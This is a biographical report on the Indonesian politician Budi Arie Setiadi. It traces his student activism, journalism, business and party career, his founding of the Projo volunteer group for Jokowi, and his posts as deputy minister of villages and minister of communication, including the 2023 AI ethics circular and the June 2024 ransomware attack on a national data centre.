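# Budi Arie Setiadi: a career from the Projo volunteer group to Indonesia's cabinet

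## Education, student politics, journalism and business before 2013

Budi Arie Setiadi (born in Jakarta on 20 April 1969) is an Indonesian politician who came to government from student activism, journalism and business. He founded and chairs Projo, short for Pro-Jokowi, a volunteer group (*relawan*), which is an organisation outside the political parties that campaigns for a candidate. Projo campaigned for Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, who was president from 2014 to 2024. Budi Arie then served almost six years in government, the last of them under Jokowi's former opponent, Prabowo Subianto. Ridwan (2026), in *Profil Budi Arie, Orang Dekat Jokowi yang Diperiksa Kasus Dugaan Makar*, still called him Projo's chair on 27 November 2026, the day the national police questioned him as a witness in a case of alleged treason against Prabowo.

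| Post | Took office | Left office | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy Minister of Villages, Development of Disadvantaged Regions and Transmigration | 25 October 2019 | 17 July 2023 | Joko Widodo |
| Minister of Communication and Informatics | 17 July 2023 | 20 October 2024 | Joko Widodo |
| Minister of Cooperatives | 21 October 2024 | 8 September 2025 | Prabowo Subianto |

He was 50 when he took the first of these posts. Apart from a period running companies, almost everything he had done before then involved organising people or publishing news.

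### Political background

General Suharto ruled Indonesia for 32 years under a system known as the New Order. His rise began with a failed coup in 1965 in which six army generals were killed, and students helped bring his regime to power. Human Rights Watch describes how the army under Suharto emerged from the coup as the strongest power in the country, and how students aligned with anti-communist parties joined the army against supporters of the Communist Party, which the government blamed entirely for the coup.

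A later generation of students helped to bring down Suharto, who resigned on 21 May 1998 after protests spread through the campuses during the Asian financial crisis. The political opening that followed is known in Indonesia as *Reformasi*, and having marched for it remains a political credential. The Jakarta Post's *Different challenges same ideals for student movements after reformasi* (2023) concluded that the student movement had kept its standing as a voice for the public, although today's students had not brought about comparable change. That may be why profiles of Budi Arie devote so much space to offices he held at 25.

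The Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle (PDI-P), which he joined in the early 2000s, also grew out of opposition to Suharto. Suharto's New Order government had allowed two parties besides its own. PDI-P formed after Megawati Sukarnoputri, a daughter of the country's first president, broke with the government-backed leadership of one of them. PDI-P won the most votes in the free election of 1999. Megawati was president from 2001 to 2004, and the party then spent ten years out of power.

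PDI-P returned to power with Jokowi, a former furniture maker and mayor who had become governor of Jakarta in 2012. The party nominated him for president in 2014, and he beat Prabowo, a former general who leads the party Gerindra. Jokowi beat Prabowo again in 2019 and then made him minister of defence. The constitution barred Jokowi from a third term. In the 2024 election, Prabowo ran with Jokowi's eldest son as his running mate and defeated PDI-P's candidate, among others. He took office on 20 October 2024. A politician allied with Jokowi personally, rather than with PDI-P, could therefore serve in both governments.

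Only parties can nominate a presidential candidate in Indonesia, but a volunteer group can supply crowds, canvassers and publicity. The president appoints and dismisses ministers and deputy ministers without a vote in parliament, and can choose them from among the people who campaigned for him. Deputy ministers help a minister to run a ministry but do not head it. VOI's *Getting To Know Who Budi Arie Setiadi Is* describes his first post, deputy minister, as that of an assistant to the minister, and counts 11 other deputy ministers appointed with him.

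### Student years at the University of Indonesia

Budi Arie attended Canisius College, a high school in Central Jakarta, and then the University of Indonesia (UI). Accounts differ on when he finished school. *Profile of Budi Arie Setiadi* (2021), from UI's Faculty of Social and Political Sciences (FISIP UI), gives the year as 1988, as does an October 2024 profile by the state news agency ANTARA. Other accounts have him starting at Canisius in 1988 and leaving in 1990. VOI writes that he "continued high school" there in 1988, an ambiguous phrase that may explain the confusion. He more likely finished in 1988, since that is the university's own date and he turned 19 that April, a normal age for leaving high school but a late one for entering it.

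He received his first degree, in communication, in 1996, eight years after he started if he enrolled in 1988. He had finished his classes by 1994 but did not complete his thesis until 1996. In the meantime he helped organise protests against the policies of UI's rector, and attended so many that the dean of his faculty began asking when he meant to graduate.

Budi Arie held his student offices during a limited period of openness under the New Order, which Jackson dates from 1989 in a thesis on the identity of Indonesian students under Suharto. He chaired the Student Representative Body of his faculty and, according to ANTARA (2023), was president of the UI Student Study Forum in 1992–1993. In 1994–1995 he sat on the presidium, or collective leadership, of the UI Student Senate. He also joined the UI Student Defenders Group, which FISIP UI connects with his concern for the rights and protection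 of fellow students.

Sources differ by up to a year on the date of the faculty post. The communications ministry, known for short as Komdigi since October 2024, gives 1994, as do the faculty and Ridwan. ANTARA has given both 1994–1995 and 1993–1994. By any of these dates, Budi Arie held two student offices in 1994, when he was also finishing his classes and had begun to work for a newspaper.

He also worked on *Suara Mahasiswa* ("Student Voice"), the UI student magazine, in 1993–1994. The ministry, Komdigi, gives his title as *redaktur pelaksana*, or managing editor, as do the faculty, ANTARA and Ridwan. VOI's "executive editor" looks like another translation of the same Indonesian words. Some profiles call him chief editor, but this report uses managing editor because the ministry and the faculty both do.

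He completed a master's in social development management at UI in 2006, ten years after his first degree. According to VOI, he decided on postgraduate study soon after 1996, but activism and journalism delayed him. ANTARA's 2023 profile could be read as saying that he only began the degree in 2006, but the ministry, VOI and a later ANTARA profile all treat 2006 as the year he finished. The subject is less certain, because VOI's list of his education records a master's in development management, without the word "social", while VOI also prints MBA after his name.

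### Media Indonesia and Kontan

Budi Arie began his paid career in the press before he graduated, working for *Media Indonesia*, a Jakarta newspaper, from 1994 to 1996. ANTARA calls him a journalist there, whereas the ministry and the faculty say he helped manage the paper, which the ministry describes as a weekly. Someone on a small staff could do both jobs, but neither the ministry nor the faculty says what he managed.

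In 1996 he moved to *Kontan*, a new national business weekly, and stayed until 2001. Sources disagree on whether he founded the paper or joined it. ANTARA's 2024 profile calls him its founder and a journalist there, while the agency's 2023 profile describes him only as a journalist. VOI says he launched the paper with the support of colleagues. Komdigi uses the verb *merintis* (to pioneer or clear the way for) and then says he became a *Kontan* journalist. Together, these accounts fit someone who helped start the paper and then wrote for it better than they fit a sole founder, especially since he was 27 and had only recently left university.

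He brought an activist's manner to business reporting. *Kontan*'s coverage was often harsh on businesspeople, and Jakob Oetama, a founder of the publishing group Kompas Gramedia, warned him about it.

### Bergerak, the campus paper of 1998

In March 1998, outside his job at *Kontan*, Budi Arie started *Bergerak!* ("On the move!"), a news bulletin for students of UI, from which he had graduated two years earlier. Profiles mention it more often than any of his other journalism.

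It came out on weekdays, under a slogan that VOI translates as "UI Student Action Media", and told students what was happening in the demonstrations. Students who protested daily needed to know where and when to meet and what had happened elsewhere the day before, and the New Order did not allow a free press to tell them. FISIP UI and VOI both date the first issue to 9 March 1998. ANTARA places it one day after a UI student demonstration held on 9 March, which would make it the 10th. The faculty's date is better supported, but a report of the demonstration could hardly have appeared before it took place, so 9 March may be the date of the protest and 10 March the date of the report.

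Either way, Suharto had a little over ten weeks left in office. At five issues a week, *Bergerak!* would have printed about fifty issues by the day he resigned. It continued until 2002. VOI lists Budi Arie as a journalist there from 1998 to 2001, the year he also left *Kontan*.

A UI master's student wrote a thesis on the paper, and Genta Press published the thesis as a book, catalogued by Open Library as *Bergerak!* (2005). The book's subtitle refers to the role of the student press in toppling the Suharto regime. The thesis had a more careful title, on the role of the student press in *influencing* the student movement of 1998, with the bulletin as its case. The thesis title's claim is easier to believe. A campus bulletin can keep its readers informed and bring them out again the next morning, but a president's fall depends on much else, notably, in 1998, a collapsing currency and the loss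 of his own ministers.

The ministry and the faculty both credit Budi Arie with founding *Bergerak!*, and neither names anyone who made it with him. A daily paper takes more than one person to produce, and he also had another job, so they are probably crediting him only with starting it.

During the protests, according to Komdigi, he worked with student activists and other graduates to set up Keluarga Besar UI, the "extended family" of the university. He also founded two other organisations, the Jakarta graduates' movement Gerakan Sarjana Jakarta and the Indonesian Professional Society, which ANTARA dates to 1998–2000. From 1998 to 2001 he chaired a UI alumni association. Some accounts describe this as the association for the whole university, but the ministry specifies the Jakarta one. In May 2022, when he was already a deputy minister, the alumni of his old faculty elected him their chair.

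### Companies

In 2001 Budi Arie left journalism to become president director (chief executive) of Mandiri Telekomunikasi Utama, a telecommunications firm he led until 2009. In 2008 and 2009 he was also general manager of a tabloid called *Bangsa* ("Nation"). He led Daya Mandiri from 2010 and has also headed NKR Investama, Sarana Global Informasi and Mitra Lumina Indonesia.

Budi Arie's business career was the longest part of his working life before government, and it is the least documented. Komdigi calls him a businessman without naming a company, the faculty's profile omits these years, and ANTARA says only that he was a director of some telecommunications companies. His titles and dates are on record, but not the size of the firms or how well he ran them. When he became communications minister in 2023, ANTARA judged from his track record that he was familiar with the field. There is ample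 evidence that he knew the press, but the only evidence for telecommunications is his eight years heading one company about which little is on record.

### PDI-P in Jakarta

Budi Arie spent much of the time between *Kontan* and Projo, which he joined in 2013, working in PDI-P. VOI writes as though he took a break in those years, but its own list of his posts contradicts this. From 2005 to 2010 he was the party's head of research and development (*Balitbang*), an office that prepares studies and policy material for its politicians. He held the post while running Mandiri Telekomunikasi Utama and, in the first year or so, finishing his master's degree.

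According to the ministry, ANTARA and CNBC Indonesia's *Jokowi titahkan Budi Arie selesaikan kasus proyek BTS* (2023), Budi Arie was head of research for the party's Jakarta branch. Some profiles describe him as head of research for the whole party, which would have placed him in its national headquarters, but there is no good reason to prefer that version.

He was also deputy chair of the Jakarta branch. ANTARA's 2023 profile can be read as saying that he headed the branch's leadership council, but Komdigi and VOI both list him as deputy. Sources differ on when he held the post. VOI lists it with the research job under 2005–2010, while another account says he became deputy chair only after the 2009 parliamentary election. Komdigi gives no years.

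In that election PDI-P ran him for the People's Representative Council, the national parliament, in the Jakarta III constituency, but he did not win a seat. He was 40 and had a company, a mid-level position in a party that was out of power, and many acquaintances among the graduates and activists of 1998. Three years later Jokowi became governor of Jakarta for PDI-P, and in August 2013 Budi Arie founded Projo to make him president.

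## Founding and leading Projo, and the deputy ministry of villages

Budi Arie had known Jokowi for about five years when he founded Projo. They met while Jokowi, then mayor of Solo in Central Java, was reorganising thousands of street vendors in the Taman Banjarsari park, according to Indonesia Business Post's *Understanding Jokowi's move to appoint former volunteers* (2023). Budi Arie, who had held posts in PDI-P's Jakarta branch, then helped Jokowi win the governorship of Jakarta in 2012.

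Tomsa and Setijadi (2018), in *New forms of political activism in Indonesia*, trace Jokowi's volunteer movement to that election. Hasan Nasbi, the consultant who organised the campaign, told them it relied on volunteers because Jokowi had to spend most of his time in Solo and could not raise large sums from Jakarta's wealthy elite, and because the sitting governor controlled access to most of the media. The volunteers went door to door and answered smears on social media. Nasbi's account of the money is incomplete, since Prabowo and his billionaire brother paid for much of the campaign.

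### Why Projo began in 2013

Within a year of becoming governor, Jokowi was the favourite for the 2014 presidential election, but he could not stand without a party. PDI-P had left the choice of candidate to Megawati. ANTARA reported the party official Tjahjo Kumolo as saying that she would also decide when to announce the candidate, and would watch political developments until April 2014.

When the Pol-Tracking Institute asked voters which PDI-P politician they would choose for president, 58.37 percent said Jokowi and 7.16 percent said Megawati (APSN, 2014). The Centre for Strategic and International Studies, a Jakarta think tank, interviewed 1,180 people in November 2013, and 29.9 percent said they would vote for PDI-P if it nominated Jokowi. Yet on 20 December, Halim (2013) wrote in *Calls mount for Mega to curb her ambitions* of reports that Megawati had begun to resist his nomination.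 Her younger brother Guruh had told journalists the day before that "her moment has passed".

According to ANTARA, Budi Arie founded Projo in August 2013. The Indonesian press reported on 21 December that PDI-P members had publicly declared the group in opposition to a "Mega-Jokowi" ticket, with Megawati running for president again and Jokowi as her running mate. VOI's *Projo Controversy* dates the group to late 2013, which probably refers to this declaration. According to the article, PDI-P members and student activists of 1998 set up Projo and asked Budi Arie to lead it, so he appears less of a sole founder than in the official profiles.

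Projo began as a revolt inside PDI-P. Its founders wanted the party to nominate Jokowi, whom much of its leadership distrusted, and they could push for this more freely outside the party's structure. Tomsa and Setijadi found the same motive across the volunteer movement, with the leadership's lukewarm attitude to Jokowi prompting his supporters in the party, and some former members who had fallen out with Megawati, to start or join volunteer groups.

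In 2014 a coalition of four parties, the largest of which was PDI-P, nominated Jokowi. VOI lists Projo among the forces that persuaded Megawati. Projo may have helped, but the polls probably mattered more. Tomsa and Setijadi write that the party nominated Jokowi precisely because he already had broad public support.

### Organisation and campaigns

Projo is organised much like an Indonesian political party. It has a central executive board with a chair and a secretary-general, an office in South Jakarta, regional and city branches, and national working meetings. By October 2019, its members had elected Budi Arie to lead it a second time, according to FISIP UI. Komdigi's *Profil Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika* calls Projo an organisation of *relawan darat* (ground volunteers), who campaign in person rather than online.

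In 2014 Jokowi's volunteers did much of the work that a party would normally do. According to Tomsa and Setijadi, they held local events and neighbourhood discussions, handed out campaign material, and watched the voting and the count. They also helped to collect money from more than 40,000 individual donors, a method new to national elections in Indonesia. Some PDI-P members tried to undermine the volunteers. Tomsa and Setijadi describe the volunteers as a whole, but they list Projo among the groups that democracy, human rights and women's activists had formed or supported. In the last weeks, as Prabowo closed the gap in the polls, these activists reminded voters of the sacrifices of 1998, a natural theme for Budi Arie, who had founded *Bergerak!*.

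But many of the new volunteer groups in 2014 were the work of well-connected political operators who joined because Jokowi was ahead. Many volunteers received material rewards, and some of the more prominent ones later got posts in state-owned companies, including a Projo figure who became a commissioner of a state bank. Budi Arie was both a former activist and a party insider, so he could be seen as either an idealist or an operator. He had backed Jokowi in 2012, when Jokowi was still an outsider in Jakarta, which supports the more idealistic reading.

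Projo campaigned for Jokowi again in 2019. In June 2018 Budi Arie told the press that the choice of running mate was up to the president. That September Jokowi praised Projo's members as "not cardboard volunteers", meaning they were not fakes, and spoke of their fighting spirit. According to VOI, he also expected Projo to become one of the country's large mass organisations.

Projo's size at the time is harder to establish. ANTARA calls it the largest volunteer organisation behind Jokowi in both elections but gives no membership figure. *Projo, Jokowi's key supporters, pledge allegiance to Prabowo* (Ali, 2023) credits the group with a pivotal role in both victories. Budi Arie has called its members Jokowi's most militant supporters.

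Tomsa and Setijadi judge that Jokowi would not have won in 2012 or 2014 without his volunteer groups, though they concede that it may be impossible to quantify the groups' combined effect on the results. Projo's own contribution is even harder to measure.

Most Indonesian parties are too small to nominate a presidential candidate alone, so they form coalitions, and the candidate often has only weak ties to the parties in them. Supriatma (2025) explains in *Indonesia's Political Volunteer Organizations* that this is why candidates want volunteers who answer directly to them. Supriatma describes the relationship between candidates and volunteers as reciprocal but often unequal, and as an opening for patronage. Both points fit what happened to Projo after the 2019 election.

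### October 2019: the farewell and the appointment

Jokowi began his second term on Sunday 20 October 2019. That evening he told leaders of his volunteer groups that Gerindra, Prabowo's party, would get seats in the cabinet. Prabowo came to the palace on Monday and said afterwards that the president had asked him to support the new cabinet (Cabinet Secretariat, *President Jokowi Asks Me to Assist Him in Defense Sector, Prabowo Says*, 2019).

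On Wednesday 23 October Jokowi presented his ministers on the palace steps, with Prabowo as minister of defence. Projo held a press conference at its office that afternoon and announced that it was leaving the president. Its secretary-general, Handoko, said that the group had fought Prabowo hard and was disappointed by his appointment. ANTARA's *Jokowi ditinggal Projo yang kecewa* reports that Karl Sibarani, the head of the Jakarta branch, objected to the inclusion of the television executive Wishnutama, who he said had never sweated or bled for Jokowi in either election.

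Budi Arie said more calmly that Projo's "political duty to protect Jokowi for two periods" was over. The Jakarta Post's *Diehard Jokowi supporters say goodbye after Prabowo appointed to Cabinet* (2019) dates the remark to Tuesday evening but places it hours after the cabinet announcement, so he must have made it on Wednesday.

In *Projo Spills Why Jokowi Tapping Prabowo as Defense Minister* (Arigi, 2019), Handoko also defended the appointment as a way to keep politics stable, which he thought the economy needed. He said Projo had discussed the matter with Jokowi beforehand. When Handoko warned that supporters might be disappointed, the president only nodded. Projo's branch in Solo, Jokowi's home city, was angrier. Its head warned that the disappointment could cost Jokowi's son Gibran Rakabuming Raka votes if he ran for mayor there.

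Reports differ on how final the farewell was. ANTARA uses *pamit*, to take one's leave, while other Indonesian outlets wrote that Projo had *bubar*, or disbanded. VOI describes only a plan to disband. Projo also promoted the hashtag #budiarieformenteri ("Budi Arie for minister") on Twitter in the days around the appointments, which suggests that it had not finished with politics.

On Friday 25 October, Jokowi called Budi Arie to the palace. "We wanted to bid farewell but then we got another assignment," Budi Arie told reporters (Gorbiano, 2019, *Jokowi taps former campaign treasurer, Projo chairman as deputy ministers*). He said he and Jokowi had discussed managing the money the state sends to regions and villages. He also admitted that supporters who had campaigned for six years were still upset, even if "the elites could be fine". Later that day, Jokowi introduced him as deputy minister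 of villages. Budi Arie then announced that Projo would not disband and that its opposition to Prabowo had ended.

The harshest criticism came from within Jokowi's own camp. Alifurrahman S. Asyari, founder of the pro-Jokowi website Seword, had already mocked the hashtag by replacing the site's contents with a call to make Alifurrahman vice president. After the appointment, Alifurrahman called Projo shameless and accused it of calling off the disbandment because it had got its post.

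Budi Arie defended Projo's position as loyalty. He said that the president had assigned him a task, that Projo had to accept it whether it liked it or not, and that the group would exist for as long as Jokowi did. Loyalty explains why he took the job, but not why the objection to Prabowo disappeared. Prabowo was still minister of defence on Friday, and only Budi Arie's own position had changed since Wednesday. There is no evidence of an explicit bargain, and Handoko's defence of the appointment suggests that the leaders had never been as angry as the branches. Still, Sibarani's complaint about Wishnutama was openly about who had earned a seat, and on the whole the critics' reading fits the week's events better than Projo's.

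### Deputy minister of villages, 2019–2023

Budi Arie was the ministry's first deputy minister, serving under the minister Abdul Halim Iskandar. The ministry covered villages, the development of disadvantaged regions, and transmigration, the resettlement of people from crowded islands to less populated ones. Jokowi said he added a deputy because Indonesia had 74,800 villages and the Village Funds had passed Rp70 trillion a year, so the minister needed help monitoring the money. The average village's share was a little over Rp900 million a year.

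His task was therefore to help supervise a very large number of fairly small budgets. Jokowi gave some of the other new deputies more specific instructions. The deputy minister of agrarian affairs, for example, had one year to meet a target for resolving land disputes. The Cabinet Secretariat's *President Jokowi Unveils New Deputy Ministers Line Up* (2019) records no such target for Budi Arie. It also mentions most of the new deputies' experience in banking, government or party politics, but describes him only as the chairman of Projo. Sakti Wahyu Trenggono, the former treasurer of Jokowi's campaign, became deputy minister of defence under Prabowo on the same day.

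Budi Arie remained chair of Projo throughout, and the group kept taking public positions on the government he served in. Tempo's *Jokowi Volunteers Call for Cabinet Reshuffle Following Graft Cases* (2020) reports that Projo urged Jokowi to reshuffle the cabinet in December 2020, after anti-corruption investigators had arrested two ministers. One of them was Edhy Prabowo, the Gerindra politician who had accompanied Prabowo Subianto to the palace in October 2019.

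In June 2022 Projo said it might register as a political party. Officials were then floating a change to the constitution that would allow Jokowi a third term. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Will Indonesia's Jokowi start his own political party to cement his legacy?* thought the announcement could be a bluff, meant to push PDI-P's old guard into extending Jokowi's time in office.

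Budi Arie left the villages ministry on 17 July 2023, when Jokowi made him minister of communication. His successor as deputy, Paiman Raharjo, was a university rector who also led a volunteer group, Sedulur Jokowi. Jokowi had now given the post to the head of a volunteer group twice in a row, which suggests that he saw it partly as a position for such people.

### Choosing a candidate for 2024

By late 2022 Projo was looking for a successor to Jokowi. Projo and other volunteer groups held People's Conferences (*Musra*) in cities across the country. They surveyed people in each region about whom they wanted as the next president and announced the results at the conference there. The groups planned to take a list of the top names to the parties in parliament.

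Conferences in several Sumatran cities favoured Prabowo, while the tourism minister, Sandiaga Uno, came first in Riau. Ganjar Pranowo, the PDI-P governor of Central Java, was also among the leading names. Budi Arie concluded that "the people want Prabowo to be Jokowi's successor". But in The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi volunteer groups poised to maintain power post-Jokowi era* (2022), he also says that Projo would follow Jokowi, and would support Prabowo if Jokowi did. This suggests that the conferences were more a way to show support for a candidate than to choose one. A member of another volunteer group called the survey a bargaining tool.

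PDI-P's secretary-general, Hasto Kristiyanto, dismissed the exercise. He said volunteer groups could go in any direction they liked because they had no place in the laws on Indonesia's political system and no solid organisation. The conferences ended with a national meeting in May 2023, after PDI-P had nominated Ganjar, at which Jokowi gave a speech about the coming election.

Projo moved towards Prabowo in stages. The Jakarta Post opinion article *Cabinet reshuffle and a shift of Jokowi's political stronghold* (2023) already counted it among Prabowo's supporters on 21 July, four days after Budi Arie became a minister. Budi Arie was more guarded. After his appointment, he gathered Jokowi's volunteers and passed on the president's message to stay united even though some preferred Prabowo and others Ganjar. In late September, he ruled out the former Jakarta governor Anies Baswedan and said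 only that the name of Projo's candidate began with P, according to Detik.

Projo formally declared its support for Prabowo on 14 October 2023, during a national meeting that Jokowi and Gibran attended. Budi Arie announced it that afternoon at Prabowo's house in South Jakarta. ANTARA's *Projo dukung Prabowo pada Pilpres 2024* (2023) reports that he said Prabowo matched the criteria for a future leader that Jokowi had set out in a speech to the meeting. Four years earlier, Projo had given Prabowo's entry into the cabinet as its reason for leaving.

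The next day, Projo's branches in North, South and East Jakarta declared for Ganjar instead, according to Lingkar.news' *Suara relawan Projo pecah jadi 2 kubu ada Prabowo dan Ganjar* (2023). Hasto's remark about weak organisation had some truth in it, because although Projo had the offices and titles of a party, its chairman could not make the branches in his own city campaign for his candidate.

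Budi Arie explained the choice, and his two roles, in interviews with the news magazine Tempo in August and October 2023. "We follow Pak Jokowi's orders," he said, using the Indonesian title of respect, but he did not describe any order. He said Jokowi supported Prabowo "even though he never says it openly", and had never forbidden Projo to do the same or reprimanded it for doing so.

Asked about a conflict of interest, Budi Arie said that as a minister he had to be neutral, which he took to mean that he would not use his powers to help one candidate. As an individual, he said, he was as free as any other official to have a preference. He added that laws, ethics and public oversight were there to prevent abuse. When Tempo asked how he would stay neutral himself, he replied that the ministry's civil servants had all signed a pact of neutrality.

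The distinction is reasonable, and party leaders who sit in the cabinet rely on it too. But the question had been about him, and the pact bound his staff. He also announced his preference publicly, as chairman of a national campaign organisation, while he ran the ministry responsible for supervising online content before the election.

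## Minister of Communication and Informatics, July 2023 to October 2024

When Budi Arie became communications minister in July 2023, the ministry had been without a permanent head for two months. On 17 May prosecutors had arrested the minister, Johnny G. Plate, over contracts for mobile towers in remote areas. Mahfud MD, a senior minister who already oversaw legal and security affairs, ran the ministry in the interim.

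Plate was secretary-general of the NasDem party and had been minister since October 2019. Prosecutors estimated that the state lost about Rp8 trillion on the towers. They said he had demanded Rp500 million a month and let contractors collect full payment for work they had not finished on time. Plate denied taking any money and said in court that Jokowi had ordered the towers. In November 2023 the court found Plate guilty and sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

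### Why Jokowi chose Budi Arie

Jokowi swore in Budi Arie on 17 July 2023, along with a new deputy minister, Nezar Patria. The president had 15 months left in office, and the election to choose his successor was seven months away. According to Tempo, the public saw the appointment as a "present" to a loyal supporter and a step towards consolidating Jokowi's position before the vote. A year later, a Channel News Asia headline still described the post as a gift: *Indonesia's 'giveaway' minister faces growing pressure to resign after worst cyberattack* (2024).

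On his first day, Budi Arie pointed to his experience, saying "This is not a new place or vehicle for me," according to VOI's *The Career Of The Minister Of Communication And Information Budi Arie Setiadi*. He had worked in newspapers and telecommunications for years, which gave him more relevant experience than many ministers bring to a new field. But that work was long past, and the ministry's most urgent problem was a set of construction contracts.

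His own remarks lend more support to the political explanation for his appointment. On his first day, he listed four challenges: digital infrastructure, troublesome online platforms, the digital ecosystem, and a "narrative" of a peaceful election in 2024. The election was the only one he described as a specific message from the president. When Tempo asked why he had got the job, he told the magazine to ask the person who appointed him, and added, "We stand in line behind Pak Jokowi. Our eyes are on him only." Jokowi may have wanted both a loyalist and someone who knew the press, but Budi Arie's loyalty better explains why Jokowi took a seat that belonged to a party and gave it to the head of his own volunteers.

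### Towers for remote areas

By the autumn, Budi Arie described his instructions from Jokowi more narrowly, as being to finish the base transceiver station (BTS) towers and deal with online gambling. The towers carry the radio equipment that connects mobile phones to a network. Commercial operators had little reason to build them in thinly populated districts, so a ministry agency called Bakti was paying for them. Tempo put the value of the whole project at more than Rp28 trillion.

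Jokowi wanted 5,000 towers by the end of 2023. Budi Arie proposed satellite connections instead of the 500 or so towers planned in Papua. He said that satellite would be cheaper, and that towers there would need soldiers to guard the construction and might be damaged once the soldiers left. He had also met the attorney general, whose office was to help review the contracts of the companies that had caused trouble under Plate.

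He told the magazine, "I don't want to know about the law, the price, the markup," because those were matters for law enforcement and his job was to get the towers running. Waiting for the trials to end would not have brought a signal to remote districts any sooner. But price was exactly what had gone wrong under Plate, and a minister who signs off on payments cannot leave it all to prosecutors. Asked how he would prevent more corruption, he gave a better answer, saying that Bakti should plan the network jointly with the mobile operators and change the business model.

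When he left the ministry, ANTARA credited him with completing 5,321 of the 5,618 towers that Bakti had planned, or about 95 percent. ANTARA attributes the target to Bakti but gives no source for the number built, and does not say how many of the towers were working. He cannot have been responsible for all 5,321, because the contracts dated from 2020 to 2022 and construction had begun under Plate. If the figure is right, it also suggests that satellites did not replace all the towers planned for Papua. Excluding Papua's 500, the plan included only about 5,100 towers, so at least 200 or so of the finished towers are probably in Papua.

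The cancellation of a second satellite project is easier to credit to Budi Arie's term. The government had ordered a "hot backup satellite" to support SATRIA-1, a communications satellite for public services. SATRIA-1 reached orbit in June 2023, a month before he took office. A Bakti task force cancelled the backup on 19 October. According to ANTARA, the contractor returned the Rp3.5 trillion that the government had paid, plus financing costs.

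### Blocking gambling sites

Budi Arie called online gambling "Pak Jokowi's concern" and attributed it to poverty. He told Tempo that the typical online slot player had a low income and could lose Rp30,000 a day, or Rp900,000 a month. Government estimates of the money changing hands ranged from Rp160 trillion to Rp350 trillion, so officials evidently did not know the size of the market. Budi Arie denied that the campaign was connected to political funding.

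The ministry's main tool was its power to block websites and other content. Ministerial Instruction No. 1 of 2023 also called for identifying the bank accounts of gamblers and operators and for educating the public, according to a legal note by Komdigi. In 2024 a presidential decree set up a task force to coordinate work across ministries.

Budi Arie reported that by October 2023 the ministry had blocked 237,096 websites and internet addresses, 171,175 items on social media and 17,235 on document-sharing sites. In his first three months it had also asked the financial regulator to freeze 2,760 bank accounts. According to ANTARA, the ministry blocked 3.8 million items in total between 17 July 2023 and 9 October 2024, an average of more than 8,000 a day.

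The high count is evidence of extensive blocking, but not of a decline in gambling. An operator can put up a new address much more easily than the state can find it, so the count may partly reflect the same businesses returning repeatedly. A blocked item could also be anything from a whole site to a single post. The frozen accounts may have mattered more than one would expect from their number, because a gambling business that cannot collect money can't fix the problem just by changing its address.

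The ministry blocked more than 31,812 gambling pages that outsiders had inserted into the websites of government institutions, and at least 31,751 in those of schools and universities. To add these pages, the outsiders had to get past at least some of the sites' security, and a much more serious intrusion followed in June 2024.

### The circular on AI ethics

Budi Arie's ministry issued Indonesia's first national guidance on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023, dated 19 December. It addressed companies registered as AI programming businesses and public and private operators of electronic systems. *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, by the law firm HBT, notes that an earlier draft covered only the first group. The circular, reproduced in InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur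 AI*, sets out nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, protection of personal data, sustainable development and the environment, and intellectual property. It also asks these organisations to manage risks, prevent racism and make sure that AI does not set policy or take decisions "concerning humanity". HBT reads this last point as a ban only on AI as the *sole* decision-maker, which is milder than the circular's wording. *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by another law firm, Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, describes adopting internal guidelines on AI ethics as the one key requirement.

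A circular does not bind as a law does. It carries no penalties and stands outside Indonesia's hierarchy of laws, explains Nandini in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, writing for the ministry's legal bureau. The bureau saw the circular as a quick way to fill a gap. Budi Arie likewise called it a "bridge" to a fuller law at the time, and pointed out that existing laws on electronic transactions and personal data still applied to AI. He promised to start preparing binding rules "in the near future" (Antara, 2023), but they have been slow to arrive. Binding standards for AI programming businesses took effect in October 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, which still describes the circular as interim guidance. The government was still preparing its national ethics rules in October 2026 (Liputan6, *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*,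 2026), and a month later a parliamentary commission proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme (CNN Indonesia, *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR*, 2026).

### The ransomware attack of June 2024

In the 2023 interviews, Budi Arie argued that the state, not business, should own biometric data, such as records used for facial recognition. On 20 June 2024, hackers broke into a temporary national data centre in Surabaya that served ministries, agencies and local governments. The attack showed that the state was protecting the data it already held poorly. The hackers used Brain Cipher, a variant of the LockBit 3.0 ransomware, which encrypts data so that its owner cannot use it without a key. They demanded $8 million for the key, and the government refused to pay.

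Immigration systems failed, and long queues formed at the main airports while officers wrote down passengers' passport and flight details by hand. The cyber attack also disrupted procurement, event licensing and halal certification. Thousands of state scholarship recipients lost their data, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Channel News Asia counted 239 affected institutions, including 30 ministries and national agencies. Ramadhan (2024), in *SafeNET lunches petition calling on information minister to resign over cyber attack*, gives 282. The larger figure may include every institution that kept data at the centre.

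The lack of backups did more damage than the break-in. Hinsa Siburian, the head of the national cyber agency, told parliament on 27 June that 98 percent of the data in one of the two compromised centres had no backup, and called this a problem of governance. Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary commission overseeing the matter, disagreed, saying, "That's stupidity." By October 2026 she was the minister in charge of communications.

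Budi Arie told the same hearing that no country had escaped ransomware (The Jakarta Post's *Communications minister faces tough questioning at House following cyberattack* (2024)). He also said that the ministry had backup capacity, but that using it was optional and government agencies had not done so because of tight budgets. He promised to make backups compulsory (Rappler's *Indonesia president orders audit of data centers after cyberattack* (2024)).

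In his explanation, he spread the blame fairly widely, and some of it does belong elsewhere. A subsidiary of the state telecommunications company Telkom operated the centre, and the agencies had turned down a service that would have protected them. But the ministry was responsible for the centre, including a policy that let its users go without backups. He had been minister for 11 months, and it is hard to see why he could make backups compulsory after the attack but not before it.

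By then he was facing a campaign for his removal. On 26 June the digital rights group SAFEnet had started an online petition under the slogan "Red Card for Budi Arie". The petition argued that the ministry was responsible for the data, so its minister should resign and apologise. It also accused the government of keeping silent about what had happened. SAFEnet's executive director, Nenden Sekar Arum, told Kompas that recent holders of the post had been party politicians of doubtful ability, and that Budi Arie showed very little understanding of the internet and how to govern it.

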